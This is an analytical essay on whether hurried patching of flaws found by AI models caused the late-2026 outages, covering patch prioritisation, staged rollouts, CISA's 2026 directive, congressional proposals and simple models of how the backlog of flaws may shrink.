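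These figures predate the surge in AI-found flaws. Predictions based on past attacks may become less accurate if AI makes it easier to exploit flaws that attackers used to ignore. The system also scores only flaws with a CVE number, so it could not have scored the Ghostscript flaw until two months after the fix came out.

Ranking helps less when fixes come in bundles. An administrator cannot install only the urgent fix from a monthly Windows update and spend a month testing the rest. For Windows, a ranking is more useful for deciding which machines to update first.

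### Knowing where the software is

A company also has to know which of its systems contain the flaw. A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the components inside each program. With a complete inventory, a company could have searched for "Ghostscript" and within minutes found the copies hidden in its containers.

A software inventory can make a fix safer as well as faster. If it lists forty programs that use an encryption library, staff know which ones to test before they update the library, including an old payroll system they might otherwise have forgotten.

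The evidence for how much time this saves is weak because Software Secured picked its own example, the quick Ghostscript repair. Inventories also go out of date with every software update, and they list components without showing whether anything uses them. A program might include an image library but never pass it a PostScript file, so staff may rush to fix a copy that attackers cannot reach.

### Blocking an attack while testing the fix

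A temporary shield blocks attacks on a flaw without repairing it. It might be a firewall rule that rejects requests resembling the known exploit, or a setting that switches off the vulnerable feature. Staff can often put one in place within hours and then test the real fix at a normal pace. The National Audit Office found that firewalls could have kept WannaCry out of hospitals whether or not the hospitals had patched their computers, which is good evidence that shields can work.

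Rules that block malicious requests rarely provide complete protection. Attackers can reword a request so that it no longer matches the rule, and a rule broad enough to catch every variant may also block requests from real customers.

A shield also changes a running system, so it can itself cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was adjusting its web firewall to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. According to the company's incident report, it was rolling out the main change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers switched the tool off through a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds. This exposed an old mistake in the code. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

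The Cloudflare failure is better evidence that urgent security work can cause outages than anything the operators published in November 2026, because Cloudflare named the flaw, the change and the mistake. The failure came four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so such accidents can happen without a flood of AI-found flaws.

### Staged rollout with automatic reversal

Cloudflare's gradual rollout system might have caught the mistake while it was on only a few servers. With automatic reversal, a monitoring program compares the first machines updated, perhaps 1% of the total, with the rest. If the updated machines crash more often or respond more slowly, the program stops the rollout and restores the previous version. This makes the last test before full installation safer and can cut the time to notice a bad fix from hours to minutes.

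The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fix breaks a proportion p of machines, a trial on n randomly chosen machines will include at least one broken machine with probability

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If a fault affects one machine in 100, a trial on 50 machines has a 39% chance of including at least one affected machine, and a trial on 300 has a 95% chance. A small company may not own 300 machines, in which case it would have to rely on its supplier's rollout or on other customers' reports.

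Some faults, like the one in Microsoft's July gateway fix, depend on the kind of load rather than the number of machines. Jay Clayton said on Fox Business that some systems have to hand off work to others after an upgrade, and that the handoffs "are not coming back as expected" (quoted in Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). A trial that checks each machine separately could miss problems with these handoffs.

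Automatic reversal has limits too. A machine that crashes during startup, as many did in the CrowdStrike failure, may be unable to restore itself. An update that converts a database to a new format may leave the old program unable to read it. Reversing a fix also brings back the flaw, so a company needs a shield ready before the rollout begins.

### Fixes written by AI

AI can shorten the time it takes to produce a fix. The best-known measurement comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, with results announced in August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems that searched open-source programs for planted flaws and tried to repair them. Together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 (about 80%). They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. The systems submitted patches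 after 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152.

These results combine the work of all seven teams, so a company using only one of the systems should expect fewer successes. The organizers could check a patch by rerunning the attack and the program's own tests, but they could not tell whether it would break another company's payroll system.

The nearest equivalent from 2026 covers AI-assisted code in general. The estimates by He and colleagues imply roughly a fifth fewer reversals per change with AI, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about urgent security patches.

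A faster supply of fixes could make outages more common, because customers would have more to test. AI would help them more by testing each fix against copies of their systems. It could, for example, replay a week of a customer's real transactions through the old and new versions of the software and report every difference in the results.

### Proving that code is safe

A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program, including those that tests miss. In formal verification, someone states a property precisely, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own space", and writes a proof that the code has it. A small program then checks every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof.

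Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Verifying the core of seL4, a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it found. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

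A proof of this kind reduces the number of emergency fixes a library will need later, but it applies only under the conditions it states. For one library used by programs for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or several tasks running at once. When the maintainers change the code, someone also has to check that the proof still holds and repair it if it doesn't.

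Administrators worry most about correct fixes that break something that depended on the old behaviour, and proofs of memory safety would not have prevented those failures. Developers could instead try to prove that the new version gives the same response as the old one to every legitimate request. They would have to define "legitimate", and the old payroll system's malformed messages would probably fall outside the definition.

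### Pacing and grouping disclosures

Reporting fewer flaws at a time also reduces the load. Anthropic already tries to match its reports to what maintainers can handle, which gives them more time to write and test each fix. Microsoft groups fixes into a monthly release so that customers can schedule staff and maintenance time in advance. Lee (2026), in *Here's a theory for why everything is breaking down*, proposes that federal agencies coordinate their updates so that two agencies whose systems depend on each other can avoid taking them down on the same night.

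Grouping fixes also has drawbacks. A fix that misses a monthly release by a day may wait another month, and customers who install the same bundle in the same week will discover its faults at the same time.

The main objection to pacing is that attackers may find the same flaws while the reports wait. To use invented numbers, if there is a 2% chance each week that an attacker independently finds a particular flaw, the chance over a standard 90-day disclosure period is about 23%. If better AI doubles the weekly chance to 4%, the total rises to about 41%. The many duplicates among Anthropic's findings are evidence that separate searches do find the same flaws, but they mostly show overlap among people who report flaws, and attackers don't publish figures.

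The security researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, whom Lee quotes, thinks obscurity once protected a flaw for years or decades and "now it buys you days". Lee also reports that Anthropic recently shortened the time it waits before making discoveries public, which adds to the pressure on maintainers that pacing is meant to relieve.

Immediate and delayed reporting suit different flaws. Before delaying a report, a finder could run a freely available model on the same code. If that model finds the flaw cheaply, attackers probably can too, and the finder should report it at once. When only the strongest restricted model can find the flaw, after thousands of dollars of searching, it is safer to hold the report for a few weeks.

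### The 2026 federal deadlines

CISA built ranking into its rules for federal agencies in June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced the directives of 2019 and 2021, on the grounds that AI may leave defenders less time between a patch's release and an attack. It sets each deadline by asking four questions:

- Can people reach the vulnerable machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
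- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE, and each agency works out the first for itself.

Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that agencies must patch a flaw within three days if at least three of the four risk factors apply. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, CISA found that only 1% of agencies' flaws needed a fix within three days and that more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The directive therefore shortens the deadline for a few flaws and relaxes it for most, which matches the waiting-time model's recommendation for a company that can tell flaws apart.

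The most urgent cases leave little room for testing. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarizes the accompanying guidance for these cases, and the summary includes no step for testing the patch. Within 24 hours of a flaw joining the list, staff should save the contents of a machine's memory, which a restart would erase, and then install the critical patches. By the end of the third day, they should report whether attackers had already got in.

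0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, an unofficial tracker, counted 75 federal deadlines for fixing flaws in the 60 days before 5 December. An agency that used every affected product would have had more than one deadline a day. Most agencies use only some of those products, but handling emergencies one at a time is much harder at this pace than it was in 2025.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable, so it was not yet compulsory during the November outages. But CISA was already setting short deadlines. On 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported an order that left agencies two days to act. If the NSA was in a hurry when its PHP patching failed three weeks later, the deadline probably came from somewhere other than CISA, because CISA's directives do not apply to national security systems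 and the NSA network that failed carried classified information.

The effect of the deadlines on agencies is uncertain. The 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize those that were late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The new rules will also affect some private companies, because FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date in December (FedRAMP, 2026).

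### Immediate patching or time to test?

Butera said that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks" over systems that attackers can exploit automatically. Lee quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as telling a conference in November that a patch has to go "instantly from being available to being patched in production" because attackers are already using the flaw. Nadella accepted that this would "create instability".

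Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote on 17 November that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worried that people would mistake them for a schedule every organization should follow. CISA, however, strongly encourages everyone to adopt similar policies.

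Much of this disagreement goes away once each side says which flaws it means. Nadella was talking about flaws under attack, and CISA's three-day rule covers about 1% of those in federal systems. A bank could patch an exposed web server tonight and spend a month testing an update to its payment system without ignoring either side.

Patching quickly and avoiding outages conflict when attackers can reach a system that cannot safely go down. If a hospital's patient records run on software with an exploited flaw, for example, either a break-in or a bad patch could interrupt care. CISA's directive can give agencies more time to patch a machine if they take it off the internet, and agencies with "severe difficulty" installing a particular patch can ask CISA for help. Wiley Rein notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch yet, or those that attackers use before CISA lists them.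 In those cases, a temporary shield may be the only option besides switching the system off.

### What Congress asked for

The House Homeland Security Committee discussed the outages on 18 November at a hearing on worldwide threats. Markwayne Mullin defended the response to the ground stop, saying that more than 4,000 planes had landed without a single incident (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). A safe fallback like this limits the harm from an outage, whatever its cause. In the Senate, Josh Hawley wanted Congress to be briefed (Saul, 2026, *Hawley calls for Congress to be briefed on outages affecting consumers*).

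Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, made the most detailed requests. They wrote to Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on AI. They asked the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and agencies including CISA, and to speed up work on tools that find flaws, write and test fixes, and block attacks. CISA would then push banks, hospitals, utilities and government agencies to adopt the tools.

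The senators also proposed a national contest to cut the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting people from it. DARPA's contest covered only the work up to a working patch. A contest that measured the whole interval would also have to count the time customers spend testing and installing the patch, where many of the delays occur. It would need to penalize outages too, because otherwise a team might win by testing less than the others.

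A bipartisan House bill would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents, strengthen coordination between CISA and technology providers, and add safeguards for the government's own AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board until January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members. That board could not compel companies to hand over evidence. A new board would be far more useful with that power, because the operators' change logs would probably settle whether security patches caused the November outages.

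An earlier bill, Representative Josh Gottheimer's AI Cyber Defense Act from September 2026, would spend $100 million on a trial giving infrastructure operators free access to leading AI models, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026). A water company could use a model to find flaws it would otherwise have missed, but if it used the model only for that, it would have more fixes to install and no more staff to test them.

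Lawmakers had not settled on new rules by early December. At a hearing on 2 December, members of a House Oversight subcommittee indicated that existing law might be enough to deal with AI-driven cyber threats (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). The same day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told Congress that his department had to watch its contractors more closely (Scripps News, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, 2026). Closer oversight might have caught two incompatible routers before they grounded the country's flights, and it would be worthwhile even if nobody used AI to find software flaws.

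## Will frequent outages last?

Frequent outages could end without any new law if the old flaws run out, and Perlroth's own explanation suggests that they might. Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, quotes her on America's "digital deficit", the flawed code that companies shipped and left unrepaired for years, which AI is now finding. Fixing so many flaws takes time, but it ends eventually unless companies keep adding new ones.

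### How long people expect the disruption to last

In her full thread, which Menon reposted on Substack, Perlroth predicted "a period of cascading failures" set off by attackers, bad updates or "our own accumulated complexity", but she didn't say when it would end. Of those causes, only bad updates involve patching, so her prediction could come true even if hurried fixes stopped breaking things.

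The phrase "new normal" comes largely from headlines. Grantham-Philips and colleagues wrote only that some people fear it. In the headline of Hale (2026), *'You do increase the risk of something going wrong'*, Brad Smith tells people to prepare for mass outages to become the new normal. Smith's words, as Silverman quotes them, are milder. He said people should be prepared for "the coming months", because the work won't be finished "in a couple of weeks". He was describing a long upgrade that would eventually end.

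The most pessimistic forecast with dates is in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column based on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security. All of them expected constant, highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months and frequent outages in 2027. Even the best case they described includes occasionally losing bank access or air travel for a day, because everyone will be upgrading software and some upgrades will go wrong.

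The agreement is striking because the group included both enthusiasts for fast AI development and people who want to stop it. But most of the leaders are anonymous, and the columnists say that the assumptions rest partly on "private intelligence", so outsiders cannot check them. The column's only probability is for attacks, not failed patches. The hedge fund Bridgewater is managing money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within a year.

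Two security veterans had given their own time spans in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports interviews with Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, and Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant. Both now work for other security companies.

| Who | When | What they expected | For how long |
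|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos | March 2026 | Upheaval as AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them | At least two to three years, so until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest |
| Mandia | March 2026 | A "perfect storm" that favours attackers | A year or two, so until 2027 or 2028 |
| Leaders interviewed by Axios | November 2026 | Constant, disruptive attacks | 18 months, so until about May 2028 |
| Smith | November 2026 | A higher risk of failed changes | "The coming months" |
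| Perlroth | November 2026 | Cascading failures | No time span |
| Levy | November 2026 | Disruption from preparing for attacks | No time span, but "not necessarily" forever |

The first three rows are mainly about attackers. Only Smith and Joe Levy of Sophos mainly discussed disruption from defensive work. Levy told Alspach that this disruption is "the stage that we are in right now". He also thought defenders already had effective protection against the current generation of AI agents.

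James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, expects a turbulent near future, after which AI could give defenders the advantage. He notes that ransomware and other destructive attacks had fallen in recent months by some measures. That fits poorly with the Axios forecast, though the 18 months it covers had barely begun. Anne Neuberger's view that AI helps defenders more than attackers is consistent with Lindsay's, but she didn't say when the advantage would appear.

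Timing is the hardest part of these forecasts to get right. In March, Stamos thought AI might be writing sophisticated exploits on demand in "six months or a year". Eleven days after Otto's article appeared, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could already write working exploits for Firefox.

### Earlier evidence on whether flaws run out

Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004) examines whether finding flaws makes software noticeably safer. It looks for signs of depletion in a US government database of vulnerabilities. If a program contains a limited number of flaws and people keep removing them, the rest should become harder to find, and reports about that version of the program should become rarer.

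Rescorla followed individual releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and grouped flaws by the year they first entered a product. He could not rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate over long periods. He concluded that the benefit of finding and disclosing flaws was doubtful. Disclosure helps attackers break into machines whose owners haven't patched, and if many flaws remain, attackers can use another one.

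A constant rate of reports doesn't prove that the supply of flaws is endless, though. If twice as many people search a program that has half as many flaws left, they may find as many as before. Rescorla's dates were also rough, because the database was not designed to record when a programmer made each mistake.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter dated the flaws much more carefully in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of whether software gets worse or better with age. They traced vulnerabilities through OpenBSD's version history over seven and a half years and 15 releases. By the end, 61% of the code was "foundational", meaning it was in the first release they studied and hadn't changed since. Of the vulnerabilities reported during the study, 62% had also been in that first release.

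People reported those original flaws less often over time, and the statistical evidence for this decline was strong. OpenBSD's security therefore improved with age, but slowly. The median lifetime of an original flaw was at least 2.6 years, counted from the start of the study. If people find a constant share of the remaining flaws each month, a median of 2.6 years means that share is about 2.2%.

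In the study, lines added or changed after the first release made up 39% of the final system and accounted for 38% of the reported vulnerabilities. The newer code looks about as flawed as the old, even though people had less time to search it.

The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD must have entered the system around the start of Ozment and Schechter's study. Human reviewers were running out of flaws they could find, but there were others they had missed.

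### What happens when the search speeds up

An example with invented numbers shows how a burst of discoveries can fade. Suppose a collection of programs contains 10,000 hidden flaws. Each month, researchers find 100 of them (1%) and programmers add 100 new ones, so the total stays the same.

AI then raises the monthly discovery rate to 10%. Researchers suddenly find 1,000 flaws a month, but programmers still add only 100, and the stock shrinks. After t months the number of discoveries per month is

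**n + (dN − n) · exp(−dt)**

where N is the number of hidden flaws when the search speeds up, d is the new discovery rate and n is the number of new flaws per month. With these values, discoveries fall to about 370 a month after one year and 180 after two. Eventually they return to 100, the number that programmers add.

In the long run, researchers can't find more flaws than programmers create. A faster search reduces the number of undiscovered flaws, here from 10,000 to 1,000, but it raises the rate of discovery only while that backlog is shrinking. For the rate to stay high, something else has to change.

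Outages could stay frequent if programmers write more new code. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the total number of code changes roughly tripled. If that happened everywhere and each change carried the same risk as before, programmers in the example would add 300 flaws a month.

Another is a better model that finds kinds of flaws earlier ones missed. Suppose such a model makes another 10,000 flaws findable a year after the first jump, and researchers again find 10% of the remaining flaws each month.

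| Months after the first jump | Original case | 300 new flaws a month | Better model after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 370 | 510 | 1,370 |
| 24 | 180 | 360 | 480 |
| 36 | 125 | 320 | 215 |

More new code keeps discoveries permanently at three times the old level. A better model causes a second burst, which fades like the first. If a similar model arrived every year, monthly discoveries would eventually swing between about 530 and 1,530. These swings couldn't go on forever, since even a very large program has a limited number of mistakes, but they could easily outlast the 18 months in the Axios column.

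AI could also reduce the number of new flaws. A developer who uses it to search code before release can repair a flaw before any customer has the program, so nobody has to install an emergency fix. This is probably the best reason to expect defenders to gain in the long run. The gain depends on developers searching new code as thoroughly as they now search old code and having time to repair what they find.

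### Programs that AI has searched more than once

In the worked example, the arrival of a better model is a guess. Stamos told Otto that each generation of models could find hundreds of new vulnerabilities in the same basic software. He described an AI system that had found a flaw in the Linux kernel, and said he was "not sure how a human could have found that".

Firefox provides some evidence. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Mozilla then searched again with a better model, an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, two releases later, included fixes for 271 flaws from that search, about 12 times as many as from the first.

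Mozilla didn't set out to give both models the same files, money and time in the two searches, so some of the increase may come from searching more of the browser. A fair test would run both models with the same budget on one unchanged version, after removing everything the older model had already found.

Mozilla was more hopeful than Stamos. It said that an excellent human researcher could have found any of the flaws, and that the number of defects is finite. If so, better models mostly speed up the search for familiar kinds of flaws, and the supply should shrink. But if Stamos is right about the Linux flaw, human experience is a poor guide to how many flaws remain. Both were describing a small number of programs, and finding one strange flaw in Linux doesn't contradict finding hundreds of ordinary ones in Firefox.

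In curl, a much smaller program, the supply of flaws may already be shrinking. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that AI tools had led to dozens of bug fixes, though most of the bugs were not vulnerabilities. The few vulnerabilities that curl's maintainers later confirmed from Anthropic's scanning service were all minor. One would expect this of a small program that many people have already searched carefully, but it would be risky to assume the same of a browser or an operating system.

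Totals for Chrome and Linux are less helpful. Chrome's published flaws had risen steeply by May 2026, but the total doesn't distinguish old mistakes from those in new code, or flaws found in first searches from those found in repeat searches. The Linux kernel team assigns CVE numbers so freely that its totals could stay high even after dangerous flaws became rare. Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in November than in October, but one monthly fall isn't enough to show that it is running out of flaws to fix.

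A better method would use the overlap between separate searches, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one team finds a flaws, another finds b, and m of them are the same, the total number is roughly

**ab / m**

Suppose the teams find 300 and 200 flaws in the same program. If 120 flaws appear in both sets, the program contains about 500, and the teams have already found 380 of them. If only 20 appear in both, the estimate is 3,000, and most are still hidden.

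By this reasoning, the growing number of duplicates among Anthropic's findings is a hopeful sign. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Teams using similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws, so the formula will underestimate the total. A large overlap may only mean that current models have found nearly all the flaws they can.

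### From flaws to outages

Outages need not rise and fall with discoveries, because somebody has to write and install each fix. Suppose the maintainers in the original example can release only 400 fixes a month. Discoveries fall below that rate after 11 months, but by then about 2,700 flaws are waiting for repair. The maintainers have to keep releasing 400 fixes a month until month 28 to clear the backlog.

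A shortage of maintainers therefore spreads the fixes over a longer period, at a lower monthly rate. Customers get 400 fixes a month for more than two years instead of 1,000 a month at the start and fewer later. That is easier on the people who test and install them, but it leaves known flaws open for longer. The real backlog looks more like this slower case, since maintainers had released fixes for only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported by early November.

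Outages could also become less frequent even if the number of fixes stays high. Organizations can learn which systems break, test those more carefully and automate their rollouts. Few catalogued flaws (CVEs) need emergency treatment, so handling a permanently high number of them could become routine without causing frequent national outages.

Outages could stay frequent for reasons unrelated to rushed patches. Breck-McKye thinks that companies build software in a way that makes it fragile, and he quotes a former Microsoft engineer's complaint that the Azure cloud service relied on scripts and manual repairs to cope with its faults. Removing every vulnerability from such a system would still leave it fragile. Raj Rajarajan told Grantham-Philips and colleagues to expect more incidents as AI adoption accelerates, because of the computing demands AI places on infrastructure.

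Attacks could also keep outages frequent. VandeHei and Allen expect many future outages to be real cyberattacks, and Thompson thinks the next series of outages may come from attackers who get through. Frequent outages throughout 2027 would confirm those forecasts but wouldn't show that hurried fixes were still to blame. To test that, somebody would have to count outages by cause.

Stamos raised the larger problem that repair may not be enough. Much basic software uses older languages such as C, which don't stop a program from reading or writing outside its own memory. He told Otto that perhaps none of this code will be safe once machines can search it so well, and that people would then need to rebuild the infrastructure underneath everything else. "And nobody is doing that," he said. Rebuilding would remove whole classes of flaw but require years of large changes to systems that other programs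 depend on.

Some equipment will never receive a fix. Its manufacturer may have closed or ended support, or the device may have no way to install updates. When AI finds a flaw in such a device, the flaw stays open on every unit. A bad patch can't break the device, but service can still be interrupted if attackers disable it or its owner disconnects it.

Hospitals that had Windows XP built into their MRI scanners in 2017 were in a similar position. They could isolate a scanner from the network, but staff might then be unable to transfer images easily to other departments. Replacing the scanner would end the problem, but it was expensive and carried the usual risk that new equipment wouldn't work with old systems.

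Large companies can spread such replacements over several years. Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, worries more about smaller organizations and government agencies, which may lack the money and skills to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. A small water company may still be running a 20-year-old pump controller long after the large software suppliers have fixed their old flaws.
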